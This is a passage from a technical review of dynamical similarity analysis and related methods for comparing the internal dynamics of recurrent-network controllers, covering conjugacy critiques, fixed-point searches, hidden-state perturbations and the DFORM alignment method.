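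These checks are harder to apply to monkeys. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) describes how motor cortex works with the basal ganglia, thalamus, cerebellum and spinal cord, so a recording from the cortex alone leaves out many of its inputs. Bu and colleagues gave their networks feedback without delay, whereas real visual feedback takes roughly 50 to 150 milliseconds and feedback from the muscles takes 30 to 50. Every network had this advantage, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it could increase every network's distance from the monkeys.

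## Whether a small distance means the same computation

Whether a small DSA distance between two controllers means that they carry out the same computation depends on what the distance measures, which has been in dispute since July 2026.

### The original claim

In an August 2023 preprint of *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow and colleagues wrote that DSA "could be thought of as quantifying how far from homeomorphic" two systems are, and that they hoped to prove this later. By "homeomorphic" they meant topologically conjugate, or matched by a relabelling of states. They dropped the hedge in the published version, writing that DSA "quantifies how far two dynamical systems are from being conjugate".

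They support this with a theorem that conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues. They also show that the DSA distance depends only on the eigenvalues if both fitted operators are normal, meaning that each operator's eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. Conjugate systems should therefore be at distance 0 if the fits are normal and capture the full Koopman operators. Real fits may meet neither condition, and the two 2 × 2 matrices with equal eigenvalues are at a distance of 0.854 because one of them isn't normal.

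The words "how far" raise a separate problem, because two systems are either conjugate or not. Consider rules that multiply a single number by a constant. Alignment has no effect on a 1 × 1 matrix, so the DSA distance is just the difference between the constants:

- Multiplying by 0.9 and by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.8, but the systems are conjugate. Raising the size of x to the power 21.85 and keeping its sign turns one into the other, since 0.9 to that power is 0.1.
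- Multiplying by 0.999 and by 1.001 gives a distance of 0.002, but the systems are not conjugate. The first settles at 0 and the second grows without limit.

If we allow only relabellings that are smooth in both directions, the first pair no longer counts as conjugate. The second pair is still a problem because its distance is almost 0.

### Relabellings and orthogonal matrices

Godara and colleagues argue that DSA searches the wrong set of alignments. If two systems are conjugate under a relabelling φ of their states, replacing each measurement v(x) with v(φ(x)) turns one system's Koopman operator into the other's. DSA instead allows any orthogonal matrix, even one that doesn't come from a relabelling.

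Many orthogonal matrices don't correspond to any relabelling of the states. A translation that comes from a relabelling preserves products, so translating the product of two measurements v and w gives the same result as translating each and then multiplying. It also leaves constants unchanged, so a thermometer stuck at 20 still reads 20 after we rename the states. Godara and colleagues give the example of an orthogonal matrix that swaps a constant measurement with one proportional to x. No relabelling can do this, because it would have to turn a constant into something that varies.

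Some relabellings have translations that are not orthogonal. An orthogonal translation must preserve the average square of every measurement, which requires φ to preserve the weight given to each set of states. If all parts of the interval from 0 to 1 have equal weight, a mirror reflection meets this condition, but the relabelling x + 0.1 sin(πx) does not, because it stretches the interval by 31% near 0 and compresses it by 31% near 1. Uniform stretching, which Godara and colleagues also list as a violation, does not affect DSA because it only multiplies the alignment matrix by a constant, which cancels in C B C⁻¹.

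DSA's delay embedding weights states by how often the recordings visit them. If the second system's recordings are exact relabelled copies of the first's, the two systems visit corresponding states equally often, so with these weights every relabelling meets the condition. The full Koopman operators then match under the infinite-dimensional equivalent of a rotation or reflection. DSA can still fail because it keeps only a finite number of patterns, and those it keeps for one network may not correspond to those it keeps for the other.

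### The Bernoulli-shift counterexample

Godara and colleagues show that the problem exists even without approximation, using two systems whose exact Koopman operators match but which are not conjugate. Both systems are Bernoulli shifts. A state of the first is a sequence of 0s and 1s that extends forever in both directions, with each symbol chosen at random. Each step moves the whole sequence one place to the left. The second system works the same way but uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2.

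To see that they are not conjugate, count the states that return to themselves after n steps. If f advances the first system and g the second, a relabelling has to send each such state to another one, because

gⁿ(φ(x)) = φ(fⁿ(x)) = φ(x).

A sequence returns after n steps if it repeats the same block of n symbols. There are 2ⁿ such blocks with two symbols and 3ⁿ with three. For n = 3, that is 8 states in the first system and 27 in the second, so no one-to-one relabelling can exist. (Godara and colleagues also attach an unchanging bit to each sequence, which doubles both counts.)

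Their Koopman operators nevertheless match. One measurement of the two-symbol system is +1 if the symbol at position 0 is a 1, and −1 if it is a 0. Applying the Koopman operator repeatedly gives the same measurement at position 1, then position 2, and so on, forming an endless chain. The product of the measurements at positions 0 and 3 starts another chain, which continues with positions 1 and 4. Every measurement is a combination of a constant and members of these chains. The three-symbol system needs two basic measurements per position instead of one, but both systems have countably infinitely many chains, so we can pair the chains one to one. This pairing aligns the operators exactly, but it doesn't preserve products of measurements, so it doesn't correspond to any relabelling.

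A finite DSA fit can fail in the same way. Suppose we record the symbol at position 0 at each step and subtract the average. Successive symbols are independent, so past symbols don't help predict the next one. A fit that keeps every pattern only moves each stored symbol one place back in the stack. With unlimited data, the two fitted operators are the same up to a rotation or reflection, so the DSA distance is 0. Yet the first system produces 1 bit of new information per step and the second produces 1.58.

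These systems are an extreme case because they are as unpredictable as possible. For systems that settle to a stable fixed point, matching Koopman eigenvalues do imply a smooth conjugacy, so a controller whose activity settles down is less prone to this false positive than one whose activity is chaotic. Godara and colleagues acknowledge related results but point out that the measurements used in those results need not be related by an orthogonal transformation to those found by fitting.

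### Conjugacy-based similarity analysis

Godara and colleagues propose an alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), that considers only alignments produced by a relabelling. Let F and G be the fitted operators of the two systems. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a family of candidate relabellings, h_θ, where θ is one or more adjustable numbers.
2. For each candidate, evaluate the first system's measurements at many states x and the second system's at the corresponding states h_θ(x).
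3. Use linear regression to find the matrix P that best predicts the second set of measurements from the first.
4. Compute the error ‖PF − GP‖ / ‖P‖, which is 0 if translating and advancing the measurements gives the same result in either order.
5. Search over θ and keep the smallest error.

In one example, the first system halves x at each step and the second divides y by eight. We measure x and x³ in the first system, so F is diagonal with entries 1/2 and 1/8. We measure only y in the second, so G is 1/8. The candidate y = x³ gives P = (0, 1), so PF and GP are both (0, 1/8) and the error is 0. The candidate y = x gives P = (1, 0) and an error of 0.375. CSA therefore picks the correct relabelling, even though F and G have different sizes.

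The result depends on the measurements. If we swap the two systems, the correct relabelling is a cube root, which a linear function of y can't reproduce, so it now has an error of 0.30 when states are spread evenly from −1 to 1. CSA can therefore give different answers in the two directions, and Godara and colleagues note that it isn't a metric.

### Tests on one-dimensional maps

The first tests were on the logistic map, which sends x to kx(1 − x). The team used ten values of k, from 2, where the system settles at a fixed point, to 4, where it is chaotic. They fitted the operators with extended dynamic mode decomposition, in which the researcher chooses the measurements in advance.

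In one test, one copy of each map used a list of sines and cosines, and the other used a list of polynomials. The dynamics were the same, so the distances between the ten maps should have followed the same pattern as when both copies used the same list. The correlation with this pattern was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. CSA had an advantage because it received both lists and could work out the translation between them, while DSA received only the matrices. The test also differed from the usual practice with DSA, in which researchers normally fit every network with the same kind of measurements.

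Another test, closer to the main objection, used sines and cosines for both copies but relabelled the states of one copy with x + θ sin(πx). As θ increased to 0.30, DSA's correlation with the reference fell below 0.5, while CSA's stayed close to 1. On average, CSA also recovered the value of θ.

The team then used delay embeddings, as DSA normally does. Each original system moves towards 1/2, and at each step the remaining gap is multiplied by either 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the system. The team made a conjugate twin of each system by relabelling its states with a wavy function. The fits used 50 runs of 150 steps, 100 delays and a rank of 20. As the relabelling became stronger, the DSA distance between twins, divided by the square root of the rank, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, while the CSA score never exceeded about 0.08.

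DSA fails here because the recordings contain different sets of eigenvalues. With r as the shrinking factor, the original position after t steps is

1/2 + c rᵗ,

which involves only the eigenvalues 1 and r. The twin's position is a nonlinear function of this, and near the fixed point it also contains terms that shrink by r³, r⁵ and so on. For r = 0.8, these extra eigenvalues are 0.512, 0.328 and smaller values. The full Koopman operators have the same eigenvalues, but the fits do not, and no invertible alignment can change a matrix's eigenvalues.

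The size of the DSA distances is less certain. The published version of DSA rescales every pattern to the same norm, but Godara and colleagues' formulas for this test leave out that step. Without rescaling, a weak pattern that helps predict a strong one gets a large coefficient, which may inflate the distance. With rescaling, a rank of 20 would make little sense for the original systems, whose recordings contain only two patterns. The test supports the objection, but it doesn't show what distance standard DSA would give at a sensible rank.

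This test also leaves unclear whether CSA can detect differences between contractions, because the team reports scores only for conjugate pairs. The contractions with factors 0.5 and 0.8 are also topologically conjugate, through a relabelling that raises the distance from 1/2 to the power 0.32 and rescales it. A strict test of topological conjugacy would therefore put all four systems at distance 0 from one another. CSA would find this match only if the researcher included such a relabelling in the family.

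In every test, the family contained the true relabelling. The delay version of CSA also used the systems' known rules to compute future states from any starting state. Researchers could do this with a simulated controller, but not with a brain. All the systems had a one-dimensional state, and none was a trained network.

Applying CSA to controllers would require a much larger family of relabellings, and Godara and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks. With such a flexible family, the search might find a match that holds only for the states it used, so researchers would need to check the match on other runs. No continuous, reversible relabelling connects a 128-dimensional space with a 256-dimensional one, so comparing networks of different sizes would mean searching over the lower-dimensional surfaces that their activity visits.

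### Replies to the objection

DSA's developers do not appear to have published a direct reply to the objection. The closest is an earlier remark by Huang and colleagues, whose lead authors include Ostrow, that a comparison can be informative without near-perfect estimates. This addresses errors in the fitted operators, but DSA fails on the Bernoulli shifts even when the operators are exact.

A broader and more persuasive reply is that a distance can fail as a test of conjugacy and still rank systems usefully. DSA's correlation of 0.671 in the two-list test was much worse than CSA's, but its ranking was not random. DSA also handles some relabellings well. Its distances stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 in the test that bent a ring of stable states, probably because distorting a repeating signal changes the strengths of its harmonics but not their frequencies, whereas distorting a decaying signal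 adds new rates of decay.

Ostrow and colleagues had also suggested searching over all invertible matrices if the only aim is to identify conjugacy. That would allow the non-orthogonal alignments that some relabellings need, but also many that don't come from any relabelling. It wouldn't help with the contractions, because their fitted eigenvalues differ.

Godara and colleagues accept that conjugacy is a strong requirement and that weaker similarities can be meaningful. Two systems might be predictable in similar ways from a fixed set of delays, or turn inputs into outputs similarly in the part of their activity that matters for the task. They object to presenting such similarities as conjugacy. On this view, a small DSA distance supports the narrower claim that, with the chosen delays and rank, nearly the same linear rule predicts both recordings after a rotation or reflection. A large distance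 is also ambiguous, because relabelling alone can produce one.

### Conjugacy and strategy

Even a perfect test of conjugacy would not establish that two controllers use the same strategy, because conjugacy is too lenient in some respects. A system that multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step is conjugate to one that multiplies its state by 0.1, but after ten steps the first retains 35% of its initial state and the second retains one part in ten billion. If a controller has to retain a signal for ten steps, this difference could determine whether it succeeds.

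Conjugacy is too strict in other respects. Suppose two controllers use stable fixed points to remember the same three bits, but the second also stores a fourth bit that never affects its actions. The first has eight stable fixed points and the second has 16, so they are not conjugate, although most people would say they use the same strategy.

Similar dynamics also don't show which goal a controller has learned. In a set of mazes where the exit is always a green door in the top right corner, one controller could learn to go to green doors and another to go to the top right corner. They could take the same route through every maze with very similar hidden states. Only a maze with the door somewhere else would separate them, and a distance computed from the original mazes doesn't show what they would do there.

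A small distance between two controllers doesn't by itself identify the algorithm either one uses. If researchers already know how one controller solves its task, the distance suggests a hypothesis about how the other works, but otherwise they have only learned that the two are similar.

### States the recordings miss

A fitted operator describes only the states the recordings visited. Suppose two controllers behave identically except in an emergency that occurs once in 1,000 runs. In 64 runs, the number of input sequences in the flip-flop comparison, the emergency has a 94% chance of never occurring. The DSA distance could then be 0 even if one controller would brake in the emergency and the other would accelerate.

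Recording the emergency may not be enough, because one matrix has to summarise all the data. Suppose a unit normally keeps half its state at each step, but in 1% of steps it also reverses the sign. If its states are equally variable in both situations, the best-fit coefficient is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.49.

The distance from a unit that never reverses is 0.01, which could easily be below the noise floor. Researchers who care about rare situations would do better to record many examples of them and fit those separately.

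Huang, Singh and colleagues found that, even without rare events, networks with similar dynamics on familiar trials can differ in how well they handle longer ones.

### Larger agents

The controllers in this research are small. The arm controllers that Bu and colleagues compared with monkeys have 100 recurrent units, and the point-mass controllers in the InputDSA study have 64. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* covers more agents. It tests 100 recurrent networks in three reinforcement-learning environments but compares the dynamics of only the ten best and ten worst.

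Researchers have used DSA on somewhat larger networks that do not act. Huang, Singh and colleagues trained networks of up to 512 units, and Bai and colleagues trained LSTMs with 128 units to match pictures. The synthetic systems in the InputDSA study had up to 1,000 dimensions, but their weights were random. Ostrow and colleagues say that DSA also suits transformers and diffusion models, but they tested neither. They applied it to large image-recognition networks, but only to summary statistics recorded during training. No one appears to have used it to compare the internal activity of large agents, such as language-model agents or robot controllers with millions of weights.

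DSA's success with small networks may not carry over to large ones. DSA studies often reduce the activity to a few principal components before fitting, and in a network with thousands of units, those components may leave out the signal that determines an action. For example, suppose a network has 4,096 independent directions of activity. One switches between −0.1 and 0.1 to indicate whether to stop, and the others each have a variance of 1. The stopping direction has a variance of 0.01, so a reduction to ten components would discard it. Two agents could then have similar fitted operators but opposite rules for when to stop.

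A large agent may also perform many different tasks, and a single operator would average over them. Raising the rank could capture more of this variety, but each step of the alignment search takes roughly 1,000 times as many operations at rank 1,000 as at rank 100. The results are also harder to check. Researchers could compare the distances between flip-flop networks with fixed points they had already found, but a large agent usually has no such independent account of its dynamics.

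## Confirming a shared strategy by other methods

When DSA places several controllers close together, they may share a strategy, but the distance doesn't show what they have in common. Four other tests can help. They take more work per network than DSA, so they suit a few representatives of each group better than a whole population.

| Test | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for fixed points | Identifies the structures behind a match | Needs the update rule and a constant observation, and can miss points |
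| Push the hidden state | Shows whether disturbances fade and which activity affects behaviour | Needs access to the running network and many pushes |
| Change the environment | Covers situations that the recordings lack | Needs a prediction of which change would separate two strategies |
| Learn a map between the dynamics | Shows which state of one network corresponds to which state of the other | Needs both update rules and a long computation for each pair |

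### Searching for fixed points

Researchers hold the observation constant at a value o\* and look for hidden states that the update leaves unchanged. Starting from some hidden state h, they adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

q(h) = ½ ‖f(h, o\*) − h‖²,

which is half the squared change in the hidden state over one step. The network's weights stay the same throughout. If q reaches 0, h is a fixed point, and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there show which disturbances shrink, grow or rotate. Because q usually has many local minima, the search has to start from many places. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a search from 10,000 hidden states that the networks had visited.

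Some minima of q are slow points, where the state still moves a little. Suppose a one-unit network updates its state near 0 by f(h) = h + h² + 0.01. It has no fixed point there, because every step raises h by at least 0.01. But q has a minimum of 0.00005 at h = 0, and the state takes 16 steps to get from −0.1 to 0.1, which may be long enough to serve as a memory. The Jacobian at such a minimum has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, as it does on a line attractor, so the eigenvalues don't distinguish slow drift from permanent storage.

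Whether this point counts depends on the threshold for q. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023) accepts points with q below 0.007, while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* requires q below 10⁻¹⁰. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) instead keeps the 100 slowest of about 1,000 candidates. The same threshold is also stricter for networks with larger activity, since doubling all the activity quadruples q.

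*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies the linear analysis with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which states that a system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a hyperbolic fixed point. For a network that updates in steps, "hyperbolic" means that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of 1, so the theorem doesn't cover line attractors or slow points.

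A search can also miss fixed points. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024), an approximate method that used as many matrix inversions as an exact method generally failed to find all 17 fixed points of a test network. The exact method works only for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions and low-rank weights, and it requires a lot of computation as the rank rises. If a search finds a fixed point in one controller but not in another, the researcher should map that point into the second controller's state space and search again from there.

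A controller's fixed points can depend on which observation is held constant. For example, a unit that follows h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + o) has three fixed points when o = 0, at 0 and about ±0.96, but only one when o = 1. Two controllers could therefore match at one observation and differ at another, so the search for fixed points should cover several observations that occur in use.

### Attractors under reinforcement and supervised learning

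Kononov and colleagues varied the constant input systematically. They used either reinforcement or supervised learning to train networks of 250 ReLU units on two decision tasks until the networks reached 95% accuracy. In the harder task, a cue tells the network which of two noisy signals to judge. After training, the team presented each stimulus for much longer than usual and let the activity settle.

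ReLU units simplify this analysis because the network follows an exactly linear rule as long as the same units stay active. The team classed an attractor as a stable fixed point if the rule's largest eigenvalue was below 1 in magnitude, and as quasi-periodic if the leading complex pair was above 1. In a quasi-periodic attractor, the activity keeps oscillating without repeating exactly. Eigenvalues above 1 only show that a fixed point is unstable, so simulated activity is needed to confirm that an oscillation replaces it.

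Networks trained by reinforcement learning often represented the stimulus with quasi-periodic activity, especially when the evidence was weak. They held the final decision at one of two stable fixed points. The supervised networks used fixed points almost everywhere. A wider spread of initial weights made oscillations much more common under reinforcement learning but had little effect under supervised learning.

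A DSA distance could have shown that the two groups differed, but not that one group oscillated or that the oscillation depended on the strength of the evidence. The analysis still doesn't establish whether the oscillations help. Kononov and colleagues say they would have to stabilise or disrupt the oscillations to find out.

### Fixed points in walking robots

*A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use fixed points to explain how well a controller copes with disturbances. The controllers make a simulated four-legged robot walk by setting the torques of 12 joints. Each controller has an LSTM with 128 cells, so its hidden and cell states together contain 256 numbers.

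The team compared two LSTM controllers, both trained with random pushes. Training traced the effect of earlier states back 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) for one controller and 4 (80 milliseconds) for the other. The 16-step controller reliably recovered from sideways forces of 3 to 3.5 times the robot's weight, depending on the direction, and the 4-step controller from 1.5 to 2.5 times.

The robust controller had three fixed points, two of them stable and the third a saddle between them. A saddle attracts the state from some directions and repels it in others. The fragile controller had seven fixed points, of which two were stable, one was marginally stable and four were saddles. When the team set all the observations to zero, including the command input, which tells the robot to stand still when it is zero, the robust robot stood and the fragile one stepped in place.

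The extra saddles may not be the cause of the stepping. The layers before the LSTM add constant terms, so the LSTM still receives some input when the observations are zero. Rush and colleagues expect that without these terms both robots would have stood still. The fixed points they found may therefore not be the ones that govern standing. They also trained only one network for each condition and used copies of it for all 100 robots in each push test. Another seed might have given a different number of fixed points.

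### Pushing the hidden state

Fixed points describe a network whose observation is held constant. Researchers can study the network in use by changing its hidden state while it acts and watching the recovery. Rush and colleagues did this as the robot walked. Changing the hidden state along the direction in which the activity was moving shifted the timing of the stride, while changing it at right angles to that direction had almost no effect. The activity returned to its normal path within half a stride.

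This is how a limit cycle should respond, since nothing corrects a shift along the cycle. If a disturbance leaves a state 30 degrees ahead on a circle of radius 1, the state stays 0.52 away from the undisturbed state at every step, even though it has fully returned to the circle. To assess recovery, researchers should therefore measure the distance to the nearest point on the cycle as well as the distance to the undisturbed state at the same time step.

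Li and colleagues summarise recovery with a finite-time Lyapunov indicator, the average rate at which two nearly identical runs separate. If δ(t) is the distance between the runs, then over K steps it is

λ = ln[δ(t+K) / δ(t)] / K.

(They divide by K − 1, which makes almost no difference at their K of 1,000.) A negative λ means the runs converge. If the distance falls to a thousandth of its starting value over 100 steps, λ is −0.069, a fall of about 7% per step.

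The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models on mazes and Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. They trained some with PPO, a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method, and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. They plotted λ for three combinations: GRUs trained by evolution on mazes, and GRUs and Mamba models trained by PPO on the Procgen game Jumper. In all three, λ was consistently negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones.

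After random pushes to the hidden state, most trained controllers quickly returned to the same loop. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving enemies or fish keep changing the controller's input.

The indicator is a poor measure of how quickly a controller recovers, because K is so large. If the distance falls from 10⁻³ to a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ and stays there, λ over 1,000 steps is −0.009 whether the fall took 50 steps or 500.

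A negative λ for the closed loop also doesn't show that the network itself is stable. The two one-unit controllers that basic DSA could not distinguish both have a λ of −0.69 in the closed loop. With replayed observations, λ is +0.10 for the controller with a = 1.1 and −0.22 for the one with a = 0.8, so running the test both ways distinguishes them.

Li and colleagues examined the network separately by computing the Jacobian of f(h) − h along one maze cycle and checking that every eigenvalue had a negative real part. This check can miss instability in a network that updates in discrete steps. If an update multiplies a disturbance by −1.5, the eigenvalue is −2.5, which passes the check even though the disturbance grows in size by half at each step.

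Perturbations can also show whether a pattern of activity matters for behaviour. When Li and colleagues gave an agent a hidden state from its settled cycle, the most common time to reach the best route fell from about 250 steps to 50. The effect remained when they kept only the directions of activity that correlated best with the route, and disappeared when they scrambled just those directions.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, linearised the dynamics of a network that controls a robot arm with artificial muscles, and found that removing the strongest dynamical patterns made the arm's movements much worse. To establish that two controllers rely on the same pattern, researchers would have to remove matching patterns from both and check that removing other patterns of similar strength harms performance less.

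### Cycles and episode resets

Li and colleagues found closed loops in the hidden states of all three architectures, under both training methods. Within one game level, the loops also looked alike across architectures. However, when an agent reaches the goal, the environment sends it back to the start of the same maze with its memory intact. Once the agent has learned the route, it sees nearly the same sequence of observations in every episode.

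Such repetition can produce a loop in a network that has no rhythm of its own, as shared rhythmic feedback did in an earlier example. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if each update shrinks the distance between any two states in a region by at least a factor of λ, the distance shrinks by at least a factor of λᵀ over one period of T steps. All starting states in the region therefore converge to one orbit of period T. They describe the resets as a periodic kick that helps create the cycles.

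To check that the loops did not merely reflect the repeating observations, the team replayed one repeating sequence of observations to 100,000 random hidden states and let them settle. Many settled into stable loops that produced the wrong actions. In the maze, those actions would have led to different observations and broken the loop. Only a few clusters of loops produced the actions that had generated the observations, and the team found such loops only in trained networks.

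This is good evidence that the trained network helps sustain its cycle. It is much weaker evidence that two architectures share internal dynamics, because controllers that take the same route receive the same repeating observations.

### Changing the environment

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by moving the starting point so that the route takes 30 steps instead of 20, or by no longer resetting the agent. A loop that follows the observations should then change its period or disappear, whereas a rhythm generated by the network should continue for a while at its old period.

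More generally, the change should make two candidate strategies produce different actions. For example, two robots might walk identically on a level floor, although one lifts each foot on an internal schedule and the other waits until the opposite foot touches the ground. If the floor drops by a few centimetres, the opposite foot lands late, so the second robot lifts its foot late while the first lifts it at the usual time.

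If two controllers both still succeed after a change, that is weaker evidence of a shared strategy than similar actions would be. The robot arm built by Chen, Tao and colleagues kept its reaching error below 5 millimetres without retraining after up to three muscles failed. But the arm can have 12 independently controlled muscles and only has to place its tip in three dimensions, so many combinations of muscle commands reach the same point. Two controllers could both pass this test but compensate for the failed muscles in different ways.

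### Learning a map with DFORM

DFORM learns an explicit nonlinear map between two systems. Like CSA, it allows only matches that come from relabelling the states. *DFORM* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt it with a different kind of network.

The method treats each system as a vector field, with an arrow at every state. Let f(x) and g(y) be the arrows of the two systems and φ a smooth, reversible map from x to y. If Dφ is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ, then φ carries the arrow f(x) to Dφ(x) f(x). The 2025 version works as follows:

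1. Build φ from a linear map followed by a smooth nonlinear deformation, which a small neural network controls.
2. Draw states from the regions of interest in both systems.
3. Carry the arrows of each system into the other and measure their angle to the arrows already there.
4. Train the linear part of φ first, then all of it, to make the angles small.
5. Average the cosine of the angle in each direction and report the lower average as the similarity.

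A similarity of 1 means that φ turns the paths of one system into those of the other, at least where the method sampled them. Taking the lower average matters because φ can squeeze one whole system into a small part of the other, which gives a high score in only one direction.

Even a linear map scored 0.904 on two oscillators with differently shaped limit cycles, and the full nonlinear map scored 0.971. Systems can therefore score high despite visible mismatches. The team also compared 30 models of human brain activity to a simple limit cycle. Models with a stable limit cycle scored above roughly 0.8, but so did some without one.

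DSA works from recordings alone and can compare networks of any size, whereas standard DFORM needs both update rules and an equal number of dimensions, although DFORM can also match a large system to a small template. DFORM also requires inputs that are constant or change only in occasional steps, which excludes most controllers in normal use unless researchers freeze the observation. The largest comparison, between two 100-dimensional systems, took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, comparing the 28,680 pairs of flip-flop networks would take more than a year.

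DFORM shows which states correspond, which a linear match can leave ambiguous. For example, if a fitted operator multiplies one coordinate by 0.9 and the other by 0.5, reversing the second axis leaves the operator unchanged. DSA would accept either orientation, even though only one puts a fixed point at (1, 1) in the right place. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues found that some alignments of recurrent networks matched the linearised dynamics almost perfectly but misplaced the other fixed points. With an explicit map, researchers can also transfer a hidden state from one controller to the other and check whether the behaviour continues.

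The standard version of DFORM ignores speed, so it can treat a controller that forgets in 10 steps and one that forgets in 100 as identical, though a speed-sensitive version is available. DFORM can also miss differences between networks that update in discrete steps if f(h) − h is used as the vector field. For example, the rules h → 0.5h and h → −0.5h both give vectors that point towards 0, so DFORM would rate them as identical, even though the second reverses the sign of h at every step and the DSA distance between them is 1.

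In the 2024 version, the team trained ten networks of each of two architectures to remember a location on a circle and rotate it according to a cue. The cue was an input in one architecture and changed the connection weights in the other. SVCCA separated the architectures, but their vector fields were similar under DFORM, even though the networks had different numbers of fixed points. In most of the networks, the stable points lay along a ring on which the state moved slowly. Three fixed points in one walking controller and seven in another therefore do not establish that the two use different strategies.

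### A small distance with different recoveries

Suppose two walking controllers have a DSA distance of 0.06 on level ground, barely above the noise floor of 0.05 and well below the average of 0.12 between seeds. An engineer then gives both robots the same sideways push at the same point in the stride. The first recovers after about 20 time steps and the second after about 200.

The two results don't conflict. Suppose deviations from the normal stride shrink by 20% per step in the first robot and by 2% in the second. After 20 steps, the first has 1% of its deviation left and the second has 67%. If the original recordings contained no deviations, both fits would describe only the shared stride.

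To find where the difference arises, the engineer can then replay the same observations to both networks and push their hidden states, scaling each push to that network's normal range of activity. If one network recovers more slowly, their intrinsic dynamics differ. If both recover equally fast, the difference probably lies in how they turn hidden states into actions or respond to changed observations. Repeating DSA on the recovery periods alone would show whether it can detect the difference when the data contain it.

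The push provides no new evidence about undisturbed strides, so it does not undermine the claim that nearly the same linear rule predicts both recordings of level walking. It also does not undermine the claim that the two robots walk with the same rhythm, although the body and the ground may produce much of that rhythm. The robots' dynamics may still be topologically conjugate, since both robots return to a stable cycle and relabelling the states can change how quickly they do so.

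The controllers do not share a strategy for keeping their balance. If both robots were pushed again 50 steps after the first push, one would be walking normally and the other would still have more than a third of its deviation left, so the engineer should not treat the controllers as interchangeable on rough ground.
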